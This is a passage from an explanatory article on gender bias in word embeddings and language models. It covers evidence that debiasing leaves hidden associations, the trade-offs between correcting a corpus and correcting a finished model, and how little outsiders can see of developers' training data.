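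Even a model that passes a bias test may have kept its old associations in another form. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for removing gender from word embeddings. The first deletes the part of each neutral word's numbers that lies along the direction from "she" to "he". The second trains new embeddings that keep most of the gender information in a single number, which users can discard. Both methods did very well on the measure their inventors had used.

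Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had been most male before the treatment and the 500 most female, and used software to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters still matched the original genders for 92.5% of the words with the first method and 85.6% with the second. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original gender of 4,000 others. It was right for 89% of them with the first method and 97% with the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

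The associations survive because words stay close to the same other words. After the treatment, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens job applications could still favour men by learning to select for the kinds of words men use.

Some of this hidden information is not a stereotype. The words most associated with women included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and any embedding that captures their meaning will place them near other words about women. A perfect result on this test would therefore be undesirable. A more informative measure would be the share of words like "nurse" and "captain" that a classifier can still sort by gender.

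Changing the corpus doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Bartl and Leavy ran a similar classifier on their embeddings. It sorted 98% of the words correctly when the training text was unchanged and 96% when it was gender-neutral.

### Correcting the corpus or the finished model

Post-training is much easier to change than pretraining because it takes far less time, as it did for Olmo 3. A developer who finds a mistake in post-training can repeat that stage, while a mistake in the corpus may mean pretraining the model again. Rewriting a large corpus also takes a lot of computing time. When Qian and colleagues chose a model to rewrite FairBERTa's text, they rejected one that was slightly better on some measures because it was 16 times slower.

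*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) surveys ways to reduce bias by changing the training data, changing instruction tuning, or correcting a model's output. Output corrections are the easiest to add to a finished product, but according to the survey, they can introduce errors from the outside information they use.

Changes to the corpus reach further, because they affect everyone who builds on the base model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the instruction data between models and measured their cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those found in people. The models' biases still depended mostly on their pretraining. Corrections made in post-training may also be fragile. Li and colleagues cite research in which ordinary further training, done without harmful intent, largely undid them.

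Hafner (2025), in *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, describes tests of 16 models and argues that developers have made only superficial fixes. Modern assistants avoid openly sexist answers, but the tested models still associated transgender and non-binary people with mental illness. In some contexts, Llama and Mistral models were less likely to continue a sentence with "nonbinary" than with "windshield". The article does not compare the same models before and after post-training, so it is better evidence that these associations exist than that post-training failed to remove them.

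A balanced corpus would not remove a preference that post-training adds, such as the general lean towards women in the hiring experiments. A developer who wants equal treatment for job applicants therefore also has to correct the post-training.

Outsiders know little about how the largest developers adjust their corpora. The Allen Institute releases its training data, so anyone can count the pronouns in it or test the effect of a filter. Google and Meta published pronoun counts for PaLM and Llama 2 in 2022 and 2023, but a count does not show whether a developer adjusted anything. As of 2026, if a company keeps a commercial model's corpus secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it reweighted text, swapped words or left the skew alone. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to look for biases in data and reduce them, but Görge and colleagues noted in December 2025 that there was still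 little practical guidance on how to do this for text.
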